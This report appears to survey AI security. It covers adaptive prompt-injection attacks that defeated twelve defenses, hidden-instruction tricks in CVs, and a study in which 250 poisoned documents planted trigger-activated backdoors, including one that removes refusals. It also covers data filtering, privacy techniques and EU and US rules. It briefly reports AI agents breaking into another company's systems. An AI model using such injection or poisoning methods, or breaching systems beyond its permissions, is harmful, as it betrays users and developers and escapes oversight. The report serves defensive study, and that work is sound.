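| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% succeeded |
| Separate filters | Protect AI | Over 90% succeeded |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% succeeded |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% succeeded |
| | PIGuard | 71% succeeded |
| Hidden checks the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
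| | MELON | 76% succeeded, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

A fixed set of attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. MetaSecAlign trains a model to follow the user's instructions over anything in the documents it reads. Only 2% of attacks in a standard set succeeded against it, but 96% succeeded when the attacker could adapt. Jain, Hartmann and Li found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that an automated attacker's first message succeeded at most 1% of the time across 21 scenarios. A test limited to the first message doesn't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

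The filters had trouble because planted instructions do not need to look malicious. Many of the successful ones read like routine notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. In the bakery's case, many legitimate web pages also invite readers to sign up for a newsletter.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best efforts of many people, but a publicly released system faces similar conditions, because anyone can try and successful methods spread.

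Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and often detailed feedback, including a filter's confidence score. They tested whether someone could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. Their results therefore do not show that the defences are worthless, and they say that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are a useful part of a broader defence.

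The results also do not apply directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the twelve defenses tested. Three of the four filters were small models that looked for signs of an attack, whereas Anthropic's system uses larger models to look for specific dangerous content in both the prompt and the answer. An attack can look like an ordinary newsletter sign-up, but few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Still, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage system, as one would expect from the study's argument.

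### Can developers prevent prompt injection?

David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can eliminate SQL injection. He bases this on how language models work. Blocking known phrases fails because there are endless ways to reword an instruction, and training only makes the model less likely to follow planted text. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

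David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In the newsletter example, the assistant can use the user's email account but the bakery cannot. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he thinks language models will always be vulnerable to it and that developers should therefore plan for attacks that succeed.

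His conclusion is a prediction. Future models might separate instructions from data in a way current ones do not, and he acknowledges that this is an active area of research. But a company deploying an agent now has to use existing models, and the adaptive attacks on twelve defences suggest that it should not rely on those models to ignore planted instructions.

### Limiting the damage

Even if developers cannot prevent prompt injection, they can limit the damage it does. David C argues that designers should accept that the model can be confused and focus more on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. For example, a stranger who sends an email has no right to read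 the recipient's other messages, so a model reading that email should not be able to read them either.

Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to forms and email as soon as it opened the bakery's page, but it could still write the summary. If the user then asked it to email the recipe to a friend, the software could show the user the address and text for approval before sending the message.

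Restricting an agent's permissions has less test evidence behind it than the classifiers do. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way, so their study does not show whether such restrictions work. David C points to two 2025 research papers on such designs, but he gives no figures for how many attacks they stop or how many useful tasks they prevent. The argument for them comes from ordinary computer security. A program without the password to an email account cannot send messages from it, whatever the model outputs.

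Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third, behind a national strategy to deter attacks and better sharing of information about threats. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The high ranking shows that experts want such frameworks, but it isn't evidence that the frameworks work.

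Strict permissions also make an agent less useful. People want assistants that can read a message from a stranger and act on it, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar. Each exception that allows this gives attackers something to exploit. The limits also depend on the software that enforces them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI moved its agents to stronger sandboxes the following month.

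Some attacks can work even if the model has no access to email, files or the internet. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attack could work without any tools because the candidate only wants a high score. The employer could also have a person read the CVs, but that would lose much of the time the system was meant to save. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

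## 2023 to 2026: controls on training data

Classifiers and restricted permissions limit the use of a model that may already be able to explain how to make a nerve agent. They have to work every time someone uses the model, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Controls on training data apply earlier, before the model learns dangerous information. A jailbreak cannot extract information the model never learned, and a thief would have to train the model on it. However, a developer cannot remove a document from a trained model. It can retrain the model without the document, which is expensive, or try "unlearning" methods, which a short round of fine-tuning usually undoes.

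### The controls, from collection to fine-tuning

The developer of the hypothetical dataset of virology papers, home addresses and novels would settle the legal questions about privacy and copyright first, because it would not have to check pages it never downloaded.

As the data arrives, the developer starts a provenance record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. If the developer learns in March that someone hacked a virology website in January, it can look up every paper it took from that site after the break-in. Without the record, it would have to either distrust all its virology papers or trust them all.

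In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, including CISA, the FBI and the UK's NCSC, published *AI Data Security*, which recommends recording the provenance of data in a cryptographically signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. An engineer who resizes an image or corrects a paper adds a new entry describing the change, and the old entry stays. A dishonest employee could still add a bad document, but the ledger would keep a record they could not erase.

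The agencies recommend hashes and digital signatures to protect the data. Comparing a file's hash with a stored one shows whether the file has changed, but anyone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the stored hash. With a digital signature, the person responsible for the file signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. The agencies want the original version to be signed, and anyone who changes it to sign the new version. They also recommend signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

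Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of links. Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The developer can detect the switch if the list's compilers recorded a hash of each picture, but can't use the hashes to detect poisoning that happened before the compilers recorded them.

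The NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify that the data and models they sell contain no *known* compromised data, though a supplier that never looked for problems could truthfully sign. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies also advise using only authoritative sources, which a hospital can do but a company that trains on a large part of the public web cannot, so the audit matters more for that company.

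### Audits, removal and records

No one can read a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents, so classifiers do most of the auditing. This is difficult because dangerous documents are rare. If 100,000 out of 100 million documents are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will miss 5,000 dangerous documents. It will flag the other 95,000 along with 999,000 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten flagged documents will be harmless.

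Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy with a number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous documents that the classifier flags. On a test set in which half the documents are dangerous, the classifier would have an F1 of about 0.97, which is close to perfect. On the imaginary dataset, where one document in a thousand is dangerous, its F1 would be about 0.16. A developer that reports a high score therefore needs to say what it tested the classifier on.

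The developer must then either delete all the flagged documents, which here would remove about 1% of its data, or pay for a second check. A stronger classifier or a biologist could review the flagged virology papers and return the harmless ones to the dataset. The reviewers are left with a concentrated collection of dangerous material, so the UK government asks developers to store it securely. It also warns that a tool for finding private information in a large dataset would be useful to criminals.

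Developers should document what the audit found. The UK government suggests "datasheets", standard forms that describe a dataset's contents and origins, and the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Developers can also use these records after training. For example, if a new model does better than expected on tests about viruses, its developer can check the audit for data that might explain the result.

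The last check covers the examples that customers upload to fine-tune a company's model, because a few hundred examples of the model obeying harmful requests could undo its training to refuse them. The uploads may contain medical records or trade secrets, so the government asks developers to respect customers' privacy and use techniques that protect it.

### 250 poisoned documents

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. A typical experiment gave the attacker control of 0.1%. Larger models need more data, so an attacker would have to write more documents to keep the same share, and on this view poisoning would become harder as models grew.

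Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

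Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor that made the model write nonsense whenever its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the model's output had visibly degraded.

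The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, once a model had processed enough of the poisoned documents.

The table compares this result with the older assumption. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

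| Size of model | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion weights | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion weights | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest of these models would take 155,000 documents, and poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 million. Someone might notice an operation that large. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or have a language model write them in an afternoon. Larger datasets may make the attack easier, because they draw on more websites where an attacker could plant documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia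 to control about 0.27% of a typical training dataset, which is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is fixed, reading a random sample of a large dataset is unlikely to turn up any of them. If the documents in the largest dataset were all as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Automated filters do better, but the attacker can compensate by publishing more. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to publish 2,500 for 250 to get through. The filter still helps, because it makes the attack ten times as big and gives the developer 2,250 caught documents in which to notice a pattern.

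### Other backdoors, and what the study did not test

The researchers got similar results with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Here they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights instead of starting from scratch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They had too few examples to say why.

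The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so a developer testing it with ordinary harmful requests would have seen it refuse. The same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is a good reason to audit the data customers upload.

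The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial model. The poisoned models had no post-training, in which a developer trains a model to give helpful answers and refuse some requests. Post-training might remove a backdoor, but earlier research on whether it does is inconclusive. Writing nonsense is also simple to learn. The poisoned coding assistant that Banerjee and Aarne imagined would have to recognise American software and add subtle bugs to it, and nobody knows how many examples that would take. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the pattern may not hold for models many times larger.

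The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, without a developer's usual filters. A filter for low-quality text would probably catch a page that ends in hundreds of random tokens, though it might miss a page of plausible but faulty computer code. Souly and colleagues leave testing such defences to future work. They point out that the defender has one advantage, since the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

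### Three attempts to filter out dangerous knowledge

Besides poisoned documents, training data can include documents that are dangerous because they are accurate, such as some virology papers. Three teams have published experiments in which they removed a field of knowledge from the training data, trained models on the rest, and measured what those models knew.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on open-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), because these models have no other lasting protection once people can download them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). In a third experiment, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons, because the models they could afford to train were too small to learn anything dangerous (*Shaping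 capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Biology relevant to weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | "Medium", size not given | 1.8 billion weights |
| What the filter removes | Whole documents | Whole documents | Single tokens, or whole documents for comparison |
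| Test of the removed knowledge | No better than chance when the model could not compare answers | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions |
| Effect on other knowledge | None observed on unrelated subjects | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology |

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, and a program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this stage without further review. A small classifier then assessed the rest by their meaning, so that a document was not removed merely for using the word "pathogen" twice. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

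The results depend mostly on the cruder first stage, the word search. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the researchers deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can work if a developer is willing to lose a lot of harmless scientific text, but it is weaker evidence of how well a precise filter would work.

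On the standard test of this knowledge, a four-way multiple-choice quiz, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second test that scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a trained model processes harmful text.

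Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tested what someone who stole the models could do. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology missing from their training data. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for all 10,000. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

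This attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a thief who could steal a model could easily afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get. Their biology documents and test questions came from a project that cost more than $200,000 and collected only harmless substitutes for real weapons knowledge. A lone amateur could not pay that, but the criminal groups RAND describes have up to $1 million for an operation, and a state with its own weapons scientists may already have the documents.

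### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in the model's score above chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, and filtering lowered that by 2.9 points. The uncertainty on each score was 0.4 points, so the effect is probably real, but most of the model's knowledge of these weapons remained. The researchers could have filtered more strictly, at a greater risk to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

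The researchers tried six ways of finding harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each one. Claude did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model, trained for the task, scored 0.94 and did most of the filtering. When the researchers combined the two, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons, despite the classifiers' high scores. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages.

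The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. They replaced the data they removed, so their models were trained on datasets of equal size and the lower score was not simply the result of less training.

### Removing words instead of documents

A long article about farming may contain two sentences about treating an infection. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label individual tokens, so they could remove the two sentences and keep the rest.

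The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. In the first, the model still read the tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the second, the researchers also replaced the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filters reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document filters did.

The second method was more effective. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. However, the largest model in the experiment had 1.8 billion weights, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

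The researchers also tried to restore the medical knowledge. Fine-tuning needed 13 times as much text to restore it after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, so the defenses weakened with size, and the unlearning method weakened faster than the filters.

Filtering a model's training data does not necessarily make it worse at refusing dangerous questions, even though it has to recognise them in order to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The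 researchers think a model can easily tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing a whole subject. It could not reliably separate one medical field from another.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained without virology papers can still use one that a user pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so it complements filtering. However, none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document.

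How much this matters depends on what stops people from making a weapon. If the hard part is finding the right information, a user who can paste it in has already done that part, and the model adds little. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models that search the web, since a person could do the same search. But if the hard part is understanding the papers, combining them and working out why an experiment failed, a capable model could help even if it had never seen the papers before. Agents that find and read dozens of papers by themselves make such help more likely.

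The test is inconclusive because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary at hand. It shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that a model without training in virology could guide someone through laboratory work. The models tested were also much weaker than today's best.

The objection also applies differently to closed and open models. A company that runs its own model can use classifiers to check prompts and answers for material such as a pasted virology paper. It could even make use of the weakness by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights and in a separate database that the model may consult only for trusted users. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights faces no such checks and can give the model any document.

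The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may work out dangerous methods by combining harmless facts from different fields. Much of the knowledge a filter would remove is also useful for developing vaccines or defending computers. In June 2025, shortly before the first two experiments appeared, the Forum reported that developers relied more on protections applied after training, because these were easier to implement and assess.

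It is hard to know how much filtering companies do. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said that the large companies could afford this kind of work, but "who knows if they do it". She thinks they keep quiet for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what or how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result.

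### Personal information

Filters for weapons knowledge screen documents by subject, but home addresses can appear on any page, and they do harm if the model repeats them word for word. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, so one of the simplest protections is deduplication, or removing repeated copies. Exact copies are easy to find because they have identical hashes. To find near-copies, a program compares the runs of words that two documents share. Deduplication would catch an address list that 50 websites had copied, but not one person's address in 50 different articles. It might also miss poisoned documents such as those that Souly and colleagues wrote, which had different openings and different random endings.

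The NSA also recommends masking, which replaces real details with invented but realistic ones. A model trained on masked data can learn the format of an address without learning anyone's real address.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The training process adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost equally likely to turn out the same way with or without any one record. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results of the training process M,

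Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The developer chooses ε, the "privacy budget", in advance. If ε is 0.1, adding one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller budget adds more noise, which strengthens privacy but makes the model less accurate. The NSA also warns that privacy techniques can take a lot of computing power. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a person whose address appears in many documents gets less protection.

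After training, the developer can test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues with the exact words. A more controlled test is to add an invented sentence containing a random six-digit code to the data before training. Afterwards, the developer measures the probability the model assigns to each of the million possible codes. If the real code ranks near the top, the model has memorised it. By planting some codes once and others 100 times, the developer can measure how much repetition leads to memorisation. These tests find only what the developer thinks to look for, and a user may find a prompt that extracts more.

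### Abusive images and copyrighted works

The UK government also asks developers to check their data for child sexual abuse material. A developer cannot lawfully gather such images to train its own classifier, so it compares its data with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations keep. These are perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or resizes a picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely.

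In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, and found links to known abuse images. LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained image generators on parts of the original, and correcting the list did not change those models. Anyone could have run the same check before training because the list was public, but outsiders cannot check the private datasets behind most leading models.

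Removing hateful or abusive text from training data may be the wrong response. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular fact. A developer may therefore do better to keep some abusive text, label it, and use it to teach the model what to avoid.

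Copyrighted novels contain harmless content, but a developer may not have permission to use them. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the automated programs that they don't want copying their site. The file is only a request, and a program can ignore it. It also doesn't affect pages that a developer has already collected. The developer would have to use provenance records to find and remove those pages before training its next model. Because the file covers only the site it is on, a novelist can ask a developer's program not to copy her own site, but the developer may still collect her book from another site that copied it without her permission.

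## 2025 and 2026: what laws and official standards require

In the European Union, a developer whose web crawler ignores a robots.txt file may now be breaking the law. EU copyright law lets rights holders use a machine-readable notice to opt out of data mining. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for finding and respecting those opt-outs. Other articles of the Act turned some of the security expectations of 2023 into legal duties. Three American states have since passed their own laws, but the detailed instructions are still mostly voluntary.

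### Copyright and training data in the EU

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, for which the European Commission has issued a template. In the template, developers describe the public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data they used. Large companies also name the 10% of web domains from which they took the most content.

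A novelist who finds her book on someone else's website can check whether that site is on the list. A small site will probably be missing, and listing a large one does not prove that the developer kept her book. The developer can also complete the template without checking whether the virology papers in its training data would help someone make a weapon.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to these duties, is more specific about copyright. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise that the web crawlers they use will follow robots.txt, and that they will avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers.

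### The security duty for the largest models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*), the developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

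This is a legal obligation, but "adequate" is no more precise than the "appropriate" and "proportionate" security of the 2023 lists. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles without creating duties, add a little detail. Recital 114 clarifies that the duty applies whether the developer offers the model alone or as part of a product. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

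The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main pre-training run, according to guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). On that reading, a developer cannot wait until release to secure a model and should also protect the intermediate copies saved during training.

### What a signatory of the EU code promises

The code's Safety and Security chapter gives more detail on what counts as "adequate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Commission published it in July 2025, and the EU's member states have also accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may use other means but must then make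 its own case. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only this chapter, but the Act applies to both companies.

A signatory starts by setting a "security goal", a statement of which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect what the model can do now and may soon be able to do. The 2023 lists let companies describe their security without saying which attackers it was meant to stop. The chapter still sets no minimum skill level for the insiders, and a developer has to plan for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack.

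A company could state its security goal using RAND's scale, as METR did in an example it wrote for an imaginary developer. In the example, the developer must reach SL3 before developing a model that can solve half of the hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR warns that the code does not prescribe this threshold and that the protections might not be enough. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the developer also has to estimate when its models will reach each higher level of risk, which would give it time to prepare.

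The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists security objectives and a measure for achieving each one. A signatory may use a different measure that meets the same objective, and may phase in protections as its model becomes more capable. Under the chapter, signatories recognise that they will often need at least the "state of the art".

Some measures are ordinary good practice, such as two-factor login, email filtering, prompt software updates and rules on USB sticks. The more specific ones protect unreleased weights:

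- The developer keeps a register of every device and location where it stores weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, with strong keys held on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- It uses confidential computing, where appropriate, to protect the weights while the model runs.
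- It admits only necessary staff to data centres and regularly searches the sites for intruders and unauthorised devices.

RAND treats keeping track of copies as an early step but places confidential computing at SL4 on its scale. The words "where appropriate" make confidential computing easier to avoid, though a developer that expects state attackers would have difficulty explaining why it hadn't used it.

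Staff and software can also reach weights through the programs that run a model. Under the chapter's measures on hardened interfaces, the developer approves each person and program with access and reviews those permissions at least every six months. A security team examines the interface software for flaws. The developer also limits how fast data can leave through the interfaces and how many people can reach the weights without going through one. It sets both limits itself, even though RAND's experts disagreed about what they should be.

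Signatories carry out background checks on people who can read or alter the weights, and train staff to recognise insider threats. They run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. They also check training data for signs of tampering, which the chapter groups with insider threats. Outsiders can poison data too, so monitoring staff alone would not catch all tampering.

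The last group of measures checks whether the others work. The developer hires outside security reviewers, has specialists attack its network and buildings, and tests the integrity of its staff. It also offers rewards for reports of flaws in its public services and has a security team respond to alerts from monitoring software. Here too, the developer has some discretion over how often to bring in outsiders and how much to show them.

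### Weak models, filters and jailbreaks

A developer does not have to apply these security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, on the argument that a thief would gain little by stealing it. That argument is weaker for tampering, because an intruder who planted a backdoor in a modest coding assistant would put its users at risk even if a better assistant were available for free. Article 55 still applies to such a model if it poses systemic risk, but the code would give the developer little guidance on what adequate security means.

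Another part of the chapter lists filtering training data as one of several ways to make a model safer. A signatory could rely on classifiers or restricted access instead. Its measures must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and it must take account of how it releases the model. These requirements favour filtering for open-weight models.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft, measure by measure, with what leading companies had published about their practices. This kind of comparison can show which parts of the code a company already claims to follow, but verifying those claims would require access to the company's systems.

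### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and in serious cases order a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Requests for information matter particularly for security, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details. A false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. Signatories also send the Commission their safety frameworks and reports on their models, and publish summaries where necessary. The Commission can therefore see more than outside researchers such as Wang and colleagues, who had to give a score of zero where a company had disclosed nothing.

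### High-risk uses in the EU

A separate part of the Act covers systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit decisions. Its duties fall mainly on the company that provides the finished system, even if another company trained the model inside it. The recruitment system that David C describes, in which a model scores job applications, would normally be high-risk.

Article 10 applies to the data used to train, validate and test such a system. The provider must know where the data came from, examine it for bias and gaps, and make sure that it is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. For the recruitment system, this might mean checking whether past hiring records contain too few women. These data input controls have a different purpose from the UK government's 2023 audit, so they would not involve searching for dangerous virology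 papers.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Its measures against attack cover data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction. The Act refers to detecting, responding to and controlling attacks as well as preventing them, so an employer's supplier could strip hidden text from CVs, compare scores with a second system, and have a person examine unusual results.

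These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Three American state laws

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models. The three laws share a "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company with a model above the threshold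 must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a framework that describes it | Publish and follow a framework that describes it in detail | Publish and follow a framework that describes it |
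| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a large developer's framework must describe its cyber security practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers tampering and theft, whether by employees or intruders. It leaves out weights already in public use, which may be the most valuable ones a company has, although courts could interpret "unreleased" to include a model that customers use online but cannot download.

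None of the laws specifies how strong the protection must be. The developer decides, writes its decision into a framework, and must then comply with it. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. For example, if a framework requires two people to approve every export of weights and the company lets one engineer do it alone, California's attorney general could sue the company. There would be much less to enforce if the framework promised only "appropriate security", so companies that make precise promises take on more legal risk than those that make vague ones.

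A developer can also change its framework, even to weaken a promise, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic's practice of publishing a record of its revisions is therefore now a legal minimum for large developers. Companies may also remove details from published documents to protect their cyber security or trade secrets, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed as far as they safely can.

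The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a law like SB 53 gives the public too little recourse. It preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also wanted government agencies to be able to set standards for companies and enforce them.

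New York has since moved towards California's approach. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with a disclosure law. New York goes further than California in some respects. A large developer must register with the state and pay a share of the scheme's running costs before it can operate a covered model there. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules that require more reporting.

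### A theft that no state has to hear about

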